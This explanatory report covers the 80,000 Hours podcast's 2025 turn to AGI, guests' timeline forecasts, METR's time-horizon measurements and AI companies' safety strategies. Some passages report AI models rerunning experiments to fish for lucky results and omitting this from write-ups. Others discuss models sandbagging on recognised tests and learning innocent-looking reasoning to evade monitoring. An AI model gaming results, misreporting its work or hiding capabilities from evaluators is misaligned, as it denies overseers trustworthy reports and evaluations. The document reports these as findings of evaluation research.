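# The 80,000 Hours Podcast on AGI and AI 2027 in 2025

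## Why 80,000 Hours turned to AGI in March 2025, and who objected

80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Its name refers to the rough number of hours in a working life. The charity is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and calculation, where their time or money will help most. It runs a website, one-to-one advising, a job board and a podcast of very long interviews. The podcast began in June 2017, according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Rob Wiblin, an economist by training, has hosted most of it, and Luisa Rodriguez later joined him as the second host.

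In early 2025 many people who follow AI came to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) much sooner than before. AGI means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, though speakers set the threshold differently. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2026, Wiblin attributed the change to OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. People inside the big AI companies were also talking about AGI arriving within a few years, and 80,000 Hours cited their views as part of its evidence.

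Guests on the show regularly use several other terms. A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI or something like it will arrive, usually given as a median year, which means the person thinks it is as likely to arrive before that year as after. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster, so progress speeds up sharply. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. Inference scaling means getting better answers by using more computing power each time someone runs a model, instead of only when the company trains it. Frontier AI companies are those that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

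### The announcement

80,000 Hours' announcement of 20 March 2025, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, rests on three claims. The first is that AGI by 2030 is "plausible", much sooner than most of the staff would have guessed five years earlier. The second is that people still have time to influence AGI before laws and norms are set. The third is that 80,000 Hours has a chance to help more people do so.

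The staff claimed only that AGI by 2030 was "plausible", and added that it was "far from guaranteed". But their argument doesn't depend on AGI being likely by then, because if the risks are large and few people are working on them, even a moderate chance of AGI within five years can make AI the best field for an extra person to enter. A bigger weakness is that the announcement doesn't define AGI and switches between that term and "transformative AI", so it will be hard to say in 2030 whether the staff were right. In the forum version, 80,000 Hours listed some support for the date: the combined forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, an analysis by the research group Epoch of what might hold back further scaling, the views of the company insiders, and a review of arguments on both sides by Convergence Analysis, whose author was about to join the charity. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder, made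 the full case in a separate article.

80,000 Hours had ranked AI first among the world's problems since 2016, but its staff now planned to spend more of their time on it. They would set a much higher bar for new content on topics other than AI, do "little to no investigation" of careers outside AI, and put less into building the effective altruism community. They would judge new work by how much it would "help make AI go better", not by how much it was about AI, so engineered pandemics still counted where AI makes them more dangerous. Old articles and episodes would stay online but be promoted less, and the staff would go ahead with a book version of their general career guide. They also said that not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI.

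When Wiblin told podcast listeners about the change on 16 April, he said there was "a high likelihood that recursively self-improving AGI comes soon", a much stronger claim than the announcement's "plausible by 2030". But he was more reassuring about the job board. He said it would list non-AI roles the same as ever, whereas the announcement had said it would raise its bar for them.

### The objections

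Most of the argument took place in the comments on the forum version, and many of the critics were friends of the charity. A commenter called Zach, who works on AI full-time, told 80,000 Hours that shorter timelines don't necessarily mean greater danger. Timelines had shortened, but there were also signs of a slower takeoff once AGI arrives, and Zach didn't think the case for AGI as an existential risk (one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) had clearly got stronger or weaker. This is a good objection to an announcement that relies so heavily on dates, but it isn't decisive, because a danger of unchanged size still deserves more attention today if there are five years left to prepare rather than thirty.

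Zach also worried that putting existential risk above every other cause seemed to require longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now. It might even require what philosophers call fanaticism, where a tiny chance of an enormous payoff beats any certain good. Several people answered that nobody needs a moral theory to object to being killed along with their children. That is true, but as another commenter noted, it doesn't answer Zach's question, which was whether the *next* dollar or career does more good on AI than on factory farming or malaria. One person estimated that a few billion dollars of campaigning for a pause in AI development might give everyone alive another year, at about $1 per year of healthy life. The estimate depends on whether the campaigning would really gain that year. Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that the risks were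 high enough to come first without fanaticism, though this "may require caring some about potential future beings".

The practical complaints were about who would now join effective altruism. Zach cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they wouldn't have joined a movement that didn't focus on their top cause, and for most of them that cause is not existential risk. Håkon, another commenter, pointed out that people often arrive through global health or animal welfare and only later take AI seriously. Noah, who helps run the student group at the University of Chicago, expected the group to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for careers advice. Someone else said sending them would now feel like "a bit of a bait and switch".

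The staff didn't really dispute this. One of them wrote that it "seems plausible this shrinks our audience". They hoped to attract other people, such as older readers who respond to urgency, and argued that careers differ so much in impact that a smaller audience working on the right problem could still do more good. A commenter offered a better defence, which was that if 80,000 Hours already thought its advice led to AI, it was more honest to say so than to keep up an appearance of openness. That seems right, but it leaves Noah's students without an adviser. The staff suggested other services, including Probably Good, which gives careers advice across causes.

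Rocky, who was otherwise excited by the new direction, pressed hardest for 80,000 Hours to start a second organisation for AI and leave the old one alone. Rocky argued that thirteen years of trust, search rankings and brand recognition would be very hard for a smaller project to rebuild. Rocky also argued that the plan might be a mistake even for someone who cares only about AGI, because if AGI is five years away, the world needs its nuclear and biosecurity experts at their best now, including those who don't believe that timeline. A staff member agreed that nuclear and biological risks still mattered, and said work on them was in scope wherever it bears on AI. Arden Koehler of the web team said that 80,000 Hours was considering a second website but not a second organisation, which would take a lot of time when the matter was urgent. More fundamentally, she said, the charity was committed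 to whichever problem it judged most pressing, and it wanted to tell its existing audience which one that was.

Håkon also raised a risk to the charity's reputation. If AI levelled off at "impressive but clearly non-transformative capabilities", 80,000 Hours would have used up the trust it earned as a broad adviser on a bad call, and its credibility could suffer for years. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours similarly admitted that it was "taking a bet" that might fail, but defended the bet as right "ex ante and in expectation", meaning on the evidence available at the time. Chana Messinger, a new member of staff, went further in the comments. She wrote that the change could turn out wrong because it drove away the audience, because AI risk was smaller than the staff thought, or because it damaged the community that produces people who care about these issues. She agreed that the 80,000 Hours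 post alone "doesn't fully make the case".

80,000 Hours gave outsiders no way to tell whether the bet had failed. It said it was planning to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, would have "a reasonably high threshold" for changing course, and would revisit its priorities after 2025, but it named no milestone or date that would trigger a reversal. This is a strange gap for an organisation that so often gives advice about reasoning under uncertainty, and a public list of conditions would have answered much of Håkon's worry with little effort. A year later there was little sign of AI levelling off. In April 2026 Wiblin was telling 80,000 Hours listeners that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could break into computers better than any human alive.

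### What happened to the podcast

Outsiders could see the change most easily in the podcast. Wiblin told listeners that a third of the interviews in 2024 had been about AI, and that over 80% would be in 2025. The 2024 archive includes episodes on why babies are born small in Uttar Pradesh, the welfare of octopuses and bees, and "the most insane things fish can do". Wiblin tried to reassure listeners who would miss such topics. He said the episodes would still vary because AGI touches government, war and the economy, and he pointed to more than 150 old episodes with nothing about AI.

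80,000 Hours' two episode lists, one up to mid-May and one after, show 26 releases from January to June 2025. Fifteen are about AI, ten are not, and one is a compilation on consciousness that covers shrimp, insects and chatbots. The AI share is under 60%, well short of what Wiblin promised, but eight of the ten non-AI releases were reruns or compilations of old material. Some of the AI releases also reused old material. *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025) mixed clips from past guests with conversations the two hosts had recorded in 2023.

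The share is much higher among new interviews, at ten out of twelve. The exceptions are Ian Dunt on why British government works so badly and Hugh White on the end of American dominance, both subjects that Wiblin had previewed in April as relevant to AGI. All four new interviews released before 20 March were already about AI. The numbers are small, but the podcast seems to have shifted its focus before the charity announced the change.

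Four of the ten AI interviews were short "emergency" episodes about OpenAI's attempt to free its business from control by its nonprofit parent. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, was the guest on 12 February, 7 March and 8 May, and the litigator Tyler Whitmer on 15 May. The other main AI releases were these:

| Released | Speaker | Subject | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Allan Dafoe, Google DeepMind | Whether anyone can steer technology | Not stated |
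| 11 March | Will MacAskill, philosopher | A century of change in a decade | 7 February |
| 4 April | Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research | Safely using AI that may be plotting against us | 21 February |
| 16 April | Tom Davidson, Forethought | AI-enabled coups | 20 January |
| 12 May | Benjamin Todd, 80,000 Hours | The case for and against AGI by 2030 (article) | Not stated |
| 2 June | Beth Barnes, METR | How long a task AI can complete | 17 February |
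| 24 June | Toby Ord, philosopher | Inference scaling and misleading charts | 23 May |

The show released its interview with Barnes in June but had recorded it in February, before the AI 2027 scenario came out. Its interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, did not appear until October.

Late in 2025 the podcast's new head of strategy posted an update, "Changes to the 80k podcast". The show had about 127,000 subscribers across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts, and 80,000 Hours expected around 80% of episodes to be about AI "for the foreseeable future". To justify hiring more people, the post cites two surveys. In a 2023 survey by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, 45% of the people who credited 80,000 Hours with significantly influencing them said the podcast was an important part of that influence. In a 2024 survey, effective altruists rated the podcast about as useful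 as the movement's big conferences for helping them have an impact. The surveys are decent evidence that the old, mixed show moved people into important work, but they predate the change and so don't measure whether the new show does.

The listeners who commented were critical. One had recommended the podcast to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since it switched to AI. Another found much of the non-technical AI discussion "highly repetitive". A third asked 80,000 Hours for guests who doubt that today's language models lead to AGI, and suggested the AI researchers François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun, and Jeff Hawkins of the company Numenta. The same commenter praised Toby Ord's episode for casting doubt on trends that other guests take for granted. A listener called Matt made the most damaging criticism. He argued that although the team said it wanted to reach decision-makers,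 it now made a niche show for people who already think AI is very important, and that no one else would ever listen.

A member of the 80,000 Hours team replied to critics that they too had started to worry that the show was "too narrow and repetitive this year", and would take the complaints into account for 2026. But they said the show probably wouldn't go back to being as interesting to that audience as it once was, because the team now had a different theory of how the show does good.

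The podcast made some adjustments in 2026. Its spring episodes included an interview on a ceasefire in Ukraine and a four-hour compilation on global health. In June, Rohin Shah, who runs AGI safety at Google DeepMind, explained on the show where he disagrees with the "doomers". None of the four sceptics that the listener had suggested appears in the two 80,000 Hours episode lists, which together run to early August 2026.

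80,000 Hours kept to its overall direction. By June 2026 it was billing its podcast as "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else", and by August the podcast had four hosts. The charity's website had a new page called "Why focus on AI", although its menu still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among the charity's core problems. The general career guide became a book by Todd, with a large new section on AI.

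## How soon guests expected AGI, and how the forecasts have fared

Benjamin Todd, Will MacAskill, Beth Barnes and Toby Ord did most of the arguing about when AGI would arrive on the 80,000 Hours podcast in the first half of 2025. 80,000 Hours also interviewed Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in February, but didn't release the interview until July. The four had different ideas about what was driving AI progress, and those ideas are easier to check than their forecast dates, most of which haven't arrived yet.

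### What was driving progress

In *The Case for AGI by 2030*, Todd identified four drivers of AI progress: bigger base models, training that teaches models to reason, more thinking time per question, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. All four depend on computing power and research. The computing power used to train the largest model had been growing more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms made it about three times as effective each year. Together, these increase "effective compute" about twelvefold a year, or roughly 250,000-fold in five years. Todd put the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at about 300,000-fold. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so on this trend, by around 2028 someone would train a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2.

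He thought reasoning training could be scaled up even further, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had probably spent only about $1 million on computing power for that stage of its R1 model. Extending benchmark trends, he expected that by 2028 AI could reason better than people, have expert knowledge of every field and finish multi-week projects alone. That would meet many people's definition of AGI, which Todd describes roughly as AI that matches people at almost all knowledge work.

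Todd's argument also explains why 2030 keeps coming up. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, better chips supply a factor of about 1.5, and most of the remaining factor of 2.7 has to come from higher spending. Companies can't nearly triple their spending every year for long. Todd expected them to reach their limits around 2030, so either AI starts speeding up its own development by then or progress slows. The argument is weakest where it infers abilities from inputs. As Todd acknowledged, compute could grow as expected and still produce a model that is excellent at tests but bad at "ill defined high context work".

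MacAskill was more interested in what happens after AGI. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he argued that AI will drive at least a century of technological progress in a decade, probably starting within three to seven years. To illustrate this, he imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Manhattan Project would start three months before Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last a little over a day, but people and governments would still think at their normal speed.

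He bases this on an intelligence explosion, which he divides into three kinds. In a software explosion, AI finds better algorithms and runs them on existing chips. In a technological explosion, AI also designs better chips. In an industrial explosion, AI and robots also build the chip factories and power stations, so the amount of hardware grows too. The software kind could start soonest because it needs no new hardware, while the industrial kind would be slower but could last longest.

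One counterargument they discussed came from MacAskill himself, who had argued some years earlier that we are very unlikely to be living at history's most important moment, and that the pace of technological change had been steady for a century. He told Wiblin that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, still tend to reason this way and don't share his current views. He changed his mind because people who looked closely at the underlying trends had made better predictions about the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He admits that he compared their records informally, and a few successes picked afterwards are thin evidence about an event with no precedent. His better argument, which is close to Todd's, is that AI is going from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, and that this can only happen once.

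Barnes runs METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she said it would not surprise her to see self-improving AI within two years of the recording, or by February 2027. She also disputed the common view that models can do engineering but not science. She thinks a lot of scientific insight consists of noticing that a method in one paper resembles a problem in another, and models have read all the papers.

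Ord argued that the gains from larger training runs had faded and that companies were now making progress through inference scaling, which gives models more thinking time. According to the show notes to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, progress was coming from different methods, not slowing. But the change affects who can afford the results, because a company can spread the cost of training over all its users but not the cost of thinking time. Ord and Wiblin discussed an extreme case from late 2024, when OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass ARC-AGI-1, a test of puzzles that most people find easy.

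### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with results that a computer can check. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. (For the rest it uses estimates.) Then it runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In simplified form:

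p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the time horizon. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people.

When Barnes spoke in February 2025, the best models had a horizon of about one hour, and it had been doubling every seven months. At that pace, it would have reached about 5 hours by July 2026, 17 months later. Doubling every four months would have brought it to about 19 hours. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reported that the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. That range implies a doubling time of 3.7 to 4.7 months, so anyone who relied on the seven-month trend was too cautious.

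The upper end of that range is shaky, though. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger set "nearly saturated". On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. That was still the latest logged update on 6 October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). The lower figures are also imprecise. Metavert lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

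METR's hired professionals are new to each codebase, and Wiblin suggested that someone who knows the code well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time, which would shrink a 16-hour horizon to about an hour and a half. If the factor stays at ten, this would only delay reaching a given horizon by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the recent pace.

The 50% threshold is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to replace staff. METR finds that, on tasks near a model's horizon, the model always succeeds at about a third, never at another third, and sometimes at the rest. Retrying helps only with the last group.

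The most serious limit is that the tasks are clean, with clear instructions and automatic checks that most jobs lack. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. For clean software work, at least, Todd's forecast looks likely to hold. Going from 16 hours to a two-week project of 80 hours takes 2.3 doublings, which would come in 2027 even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

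### Is AI getting too expensive?

At first Ord seemed to have won this argument. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recorded in January, Wiblin (2026) said that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think. He said that some AI agents now cost about as much per hour as a human software engineer. Going from no thinking time to one minute had been feasible, he said, but there weren't enough chips in the world to go to ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary questions.

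More reasoning training didn't look like an easy solution either. Ord estimated that it might use computing power only one-millionth as efficiently as the older method of predicting the next word, because a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and get feedback only on whether its answer was right. But Wiblin wasn't confident in this line of argument, because whenever scaling one thing had stopped bringing gains, the companies had found something else to scale.

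In a February update, 80,000 Hours (2026) reported Epoch AI's reply to Ord, which was that he had looked at what the best models cost at launch, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI also objected that his one-millionth figure relied on thin data from early reasoning models. OpenAI, for example, matched its ARC-AGI-1 result a year later for $11 a question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) partly supports both sides. It found that the price of a given benchmark score falls remarkably fast, but also that much of the progress on hard benchmarks has needed more expensive models.

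An analysis by Redwood Research changed Wiblin's mind in July. Using METR's data, it estimated that a successful AI run cost around 3% of what a person would cost for the same task, and that this share hadn't risen as tasks got longer. Models write far more reasoning than they used to, but mainly because people now give them much bigger tasks, which also cost more when people do them.

Redwood also attributed Ord's much higher figures to his method. Ord took the budget per task that a model needed to reach its full time horizon and divided it by that horizon. But the budget has to cover the longest tasks the model completes, which are well beyond its horizon, so this method overstates the hourly cost. GPT-5's median cost for the one- to two-hour tasks it completed was $1.29, whereas Ord's method implied a budget of over $10.

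Redwood's correction looks right, although the 3% figure probably makes AI look cheaper than it is. Models tend to succeed at tasks that are cheap for their length, so the flat trend is better evidence than the figure itself. Wiblin also warned that this was one analysis of one benchmark. Still, the case that AI labour is becoming unaffordable is now weak. Wiblin's best guess was that Anthropic charges more than twice what it costs to answer a prompt, which weakens the case further. The 3% figure also means that a company could let a model think about 30 times longer and pay no more than it would for a person. The gains are uncertain, but AI companies might well try this in place of their own researchers, who are extremely expensive.

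### From coding to research

MacAskill's software explosion needs AI that can do AI research, and most of the evidence that this is close comes from coding. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) makes the optimistic case that AI can already automate a major component of AI research and development. He cites Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems. Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of the code the company merges, and that each employee ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier.

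Wiblin replied that writing code is only one part of research, and that it takes up a shrinking share of researchers' time once AI does it. He was also unimpressed by Anthropic's finding that Mythos suggested a better research direction than Anthropic's staff 64% of the time, because that figure covered cases where the staff already knew they had gone wrong. The figure was 20% where they thought they had chosen well, and AI models judged both sets of cases.

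In a post shared on the EA Forum, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI complained that the debate about an intelligence explosion relied on shaky data, and they called for experiments. Epoch has since run one, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It chose a recently invented training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the method, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong baseline. The models had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

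Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up omitted the reruns. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training and still didn't fully match its results, so coming up with ideas isn't the only difficulty.

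This is the best direct test so far, but one method is a small sample. The comparison is also harsh, because Owen and Bye measured the models against a published success, and many human researchers with the same budget would have found nothing. But those researchers wouldn't usually have exaggerated their results, and a researcher whose every claim needs checking saves much less time. Another 2026 piece, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast and plan to repeat the test.

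AI has the same trouble outside research. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-defined tasks from 44 professions, AI graders now prefer the human's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. But when Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so Wiblin counted it as a partial success, but he still called AI's performance on messy work the one major disappointment of his year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

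Wiblin expressed his doubts about AI's progress in mathematics before the biggest results came out. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points. Wiblin was impressed, but said in July that he was a little surprised AI hadn't done more in mathematics. Live Science reported in September 2026, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that OpenAI had since published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

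These results matter less for his forecast than one might expect, because he had already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics and decided to watch the messy work instead. The May result makes Barnes's view of insight more plausible, because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. Ord answers that mathematicians also have to choose which questions are interesting and invent new concepts, in addition to proving stated claims. A human mathematician, Paul Erdős, posed the conjecture that AI disproved in May.

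### How the forecasts moved

At the start of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI in July 2031, six and a half years away. By January 2026 they expected it in November 2033, almost eight years away. These dates aren't directly comparable with Todd's, because Metaculus sets a high bar for this question, which requires that the system also be able to control a robot that assembles a model car.

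Wiblin attributed the change partly to Ord's arguments about cost and partly to disappointing results from reasoning models. People had hoped that training models to reason about maths and code would make them better at everything, but the models still couldn't reliably book a flight. 80,000 Hours (2025) had told newsletter readers in June that there was "a good chance" AGI wouldn't arrive by 2030.

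The mood reversed while Wiblin was finishing his January review, after programmers discovered in December that Claude Opus 4.5 could handle long projects alone. As far as he could tell, models had improved without a conceptual breakthrough, by becoming less likely to fail at each step. Small improvements of this kind add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred-step task 37% of the time, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% per step increases that to 90%.

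By July, Wiblin's own forecast had shortened by about a year. He tracks the full automation of AI research and development, not AGI as such:

| Wiblin's view of full automation | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would be shocked by it in | 2027 | 2026 |
| Can imagine it in | 2028 | 2027 |
| Finds it plausible by | 2029 or 2030 | 2028 |

He still thought it could take until the mid-2030s, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how much training a model on tasks whose results can be checked improves it at tasks whose results can't, or how much a shortage of chips would slow a company whose researchers were all AIs.

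Ord's return to the show was recorded the day before Wiblin's July review and released in August. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord calls an intelligence explosion credible but unlikely. He points out that even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what time horizon would count as AGI. He also doubts that the method behind the gains in maths and coding will carry over to business, because an AI learning to run a profitable café that way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

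His median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and has at least doubled the speed of scientific progress, a bar well above Todd's AGI. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred. If he splits the remaining 20% evenly between the two ends, he gives a 10% chance of AI that powerful arriving before mid-2029.

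## What guests said about the strategy of AI companies

If AGI arrives within a few years, a handful of companies will make most of the early decisions about it. Guests disagreed about how much choice those companies have. Insiders stressed that a developer who holds back may lose to one who doesn't. Outside critics accepted that this pressure was real but suspected that companies were also using it as an excuse.

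### The case for working from inside

Allan Dafoe runs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he said he joined the company because an adviser inside it understands its decisions better and has access to more of the people who make them. He thinks that turning points in history depend a lot on who is present when decisions are made, and he rates DeepMind's leaders highly for caution and wisdom. His praise is weak evidence because he works for them, but his point about access doesn't depend on it.

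Dafoe's view of how much companies can choose comes from his earlier academic work on technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own logic and people have to adapt. Critics of the idea say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology only until someone else uses it to get ahead. In his main example, Japan's Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan went without firearms for about 200 years. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and cannon, and Japan rushed to modernise. Wiblin added that Japan could hold out for so long only because it was an island. An AI company has much less time, because its rivals release new models every few months.

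Dafoe still thinks people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. Someone could have invented the seatbelt before the car, and he sees AGI safety research as a similar attempt. But companies will do a lot of safety work anyway, because an assistant that ignores its user is a bad product. Researchers worried about AGI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Dafoe suggested that without them, the market might have produced it a couple of years later. He would therefore put extra effort into problems that companies don't have to solve to sell today's products, such as an AI that hides its misalignment. By this standard, safety staff at a company add less when they help to ship the next model, since that work is the most likely to have happened without them.

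Nick Joseph of Anthropic defended the company's responsible scaling policy in an older interview that Wiblin and Rodriguez excerpted in their February compilation. The policy lists capabilities that Anthropic considers too dangerous to train without safeguards. One is the ability to help a non-expert make a mass-casualty weapon as easily as an expert could. Anthropic designs its tests to detect when a model is getting close to such a capability. Joseph's main argument was that the policy ties Anthropic's commercial success to its safety work, because the company can't train the next model until the safeguards are ready.

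Wiblin asked what would happen if Anthropic built a model that it couldn't protect from Chinese or Russian hackers. The policy would require it to stop, less careful rivals would carry on, and after some months Anthropic would have to take the risk or become irrelevant. Joseph answered that companies can fail in many ways and this was one of them. He also hoped that the danger would be obvious by then. He said people reject a pause today because they don't believe in the risk, and a concrete threat would make a much clearer case for pausing.

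Beth Barnes of METR described how that hope could fail. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she worried that companies would see signs of serious misalignment, wonder whether they were noise, and train the model until the signs went away. The evidence would then be too ambiguous to change anyone's plans.

### Locally reasonable, globally reckless

Barnes told Wiblin that the companies were being "extremely irresponsible" compared with what humanity would endorse if it knew all the facts. But she said that many of the people inside them were behaving reasonably much of the time, given their incentives. 80,000 Hours summed this up as "locally reasonable, but globally reckless".

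Dafoe calls problems of this kind "structural risks", which he and Remco Zwetsloot wrote about in 2019. The danger comes from the situation people are in rather than from a faulty machine or a criminal. His example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which legitimate leaders with working weapons still gambled with nuclear war. He and Barnes therefore agree on much of the diagnosis.

Barnes said METR had originally hoped to keep the total risk of catastrophe from AI below 1%, which would mean about 0.1% for each release, since there will be many. She guessed that with new models people could be perhaps 98% or 99% confident of avoiding catastrophe. If ten releases each carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. At 0.1% each, it would be about 1%. The risks aren't independent, because one blind spot could affect every test, so the true total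 would be lower than 9.6%. It would still exceed METR's original target unless the risks overlapped almost completely.

She attributed only part of this to competition. When she worked at OpenAI, many colleagues would admit, if she asked the right questions, that there was a 10% or 20% chance their work would lead to something like the death of everyone, but "it just wasn't really connecting," she said.

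Her favourite historical comparison is the Manhattan Project. Several scientists joined only because they feared that the Nazis would be the only ones with a nuclear bomb. When that fear turned out to be groundless, almost all of them stayed. Wiblin drew from this a general test for people who say they must do something because of X. The test is whether they try to find out if X is true, whether they try to change X, and whether they stop when X goes away.

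This is the most useful idea in these interviews for judging companies that blame competition, and California's bill SB 1047 tested those companies. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, the revised bill covered only models that cost at least $100 million to develop, and mainly required frontier companies to write and publish safety plans. Wiblin said the companies had campaigned hard against it, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic was an exception. Wiblin described it as neutral to positive on the final draft, and said its chief executive had called the bill fairly easy to comply with.

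Barnes was more forgiving than Wiblin. She thought SB 1047 would have been harder to oppose if someone had already shown what a good safety case looks like and what it costs. Toby Ord was more critical, and 80,000 Hours titled a chapter of his interview "Companies made a strategic error shooting down SB 1047". Dafoe's theory gives one reason to agree. If competition stops a company from being careful alone, it should welcome a rule that also binds its rivals. The bill would have helped only a little, since publishing a plan is much less demanding than slowing down, but that also makes the opposition harder to excuse.

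Wiblin made a similar complaint to Dafoe, that companies keep asking for regulation but never back a specific law that would burden them much. Dafoe pointed to Google's voluntary commitments to the White House and at two international summits, and said that staff had worked hard to honour them. He added that Google was helping to work out the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Only the code of practice involves a binding law, and helping to work out the details of a law already in force doesn't show that Google wanted it.

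### Testing and outside auditors

Companies tend to concentrate their safety testing just before they release a model to the public. Barnes thinks this is the wrong time, because a model becomes dangerous as soon as it exists. Someone can steal it or misuse it inside the company, and a company that has just spent a fortune on it will badly want to use it. Public release is easier to reverse, as long as the company keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) to itself, and it lets outside experts warn people about the model's dangers. Barnes even suggested, as "a bit of a hot take", that testing before release could do harm if it delays outsiders finding out what a company has.

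She would rather see companies test their current best model before they start training the next one, and ask how close the next one might come to a dangerous threshold. They could also take smaller steps. Wiblin gave the example of using three times as much computing power instead of ten times as much, then stopping to check.

Barnes also wants testers to switch off a model's safeguards and add any cheap improvements, since a thief could do both. She worried about models like OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning outsiders couldn't read. Such a model might recognise a test and deliberately do a mediocre job. She thought this unlikely at the time, but a dangerous model hiding its abilities would get the same result as a weak one. Reading the reasoning would help, but only as long as it reflects how the model reaches its answer. If a company penalises reasoning that looks suspicious, Barnes said, the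 model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning instead.

Even Dafoe agreed that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own models. He called their safety frameworks a first guess at future rules, and said that governments and third-party evaluators would have to be involved. Barnes recalled Joseph saying that the main obstacle was a shortage of outsiders with the technical skill. She flatly disagreed, saying that METR had the skill and had offered several arrangements, including one where the company runs the tests and an outsider reviews the results and asks for more experiments. Companies often wanted a promise to run some test on every model, so that they could say someone had tested it. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no formal right to warn anyone, so Barnes refused to call this work meaningful oversight. She accepted part of the blame because METR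 had mostly been "asking nicely" so far.

She wanted METR to be free to say when a company had ignored its recommendation, and she wanted the company's employees to see what METR had been told so they could check it. She thought all this would take at most a few percent of the effort a company spends on making a model more capable. She was optimistic that METR would get much better access fairly soon, once it had the staff to push for it.

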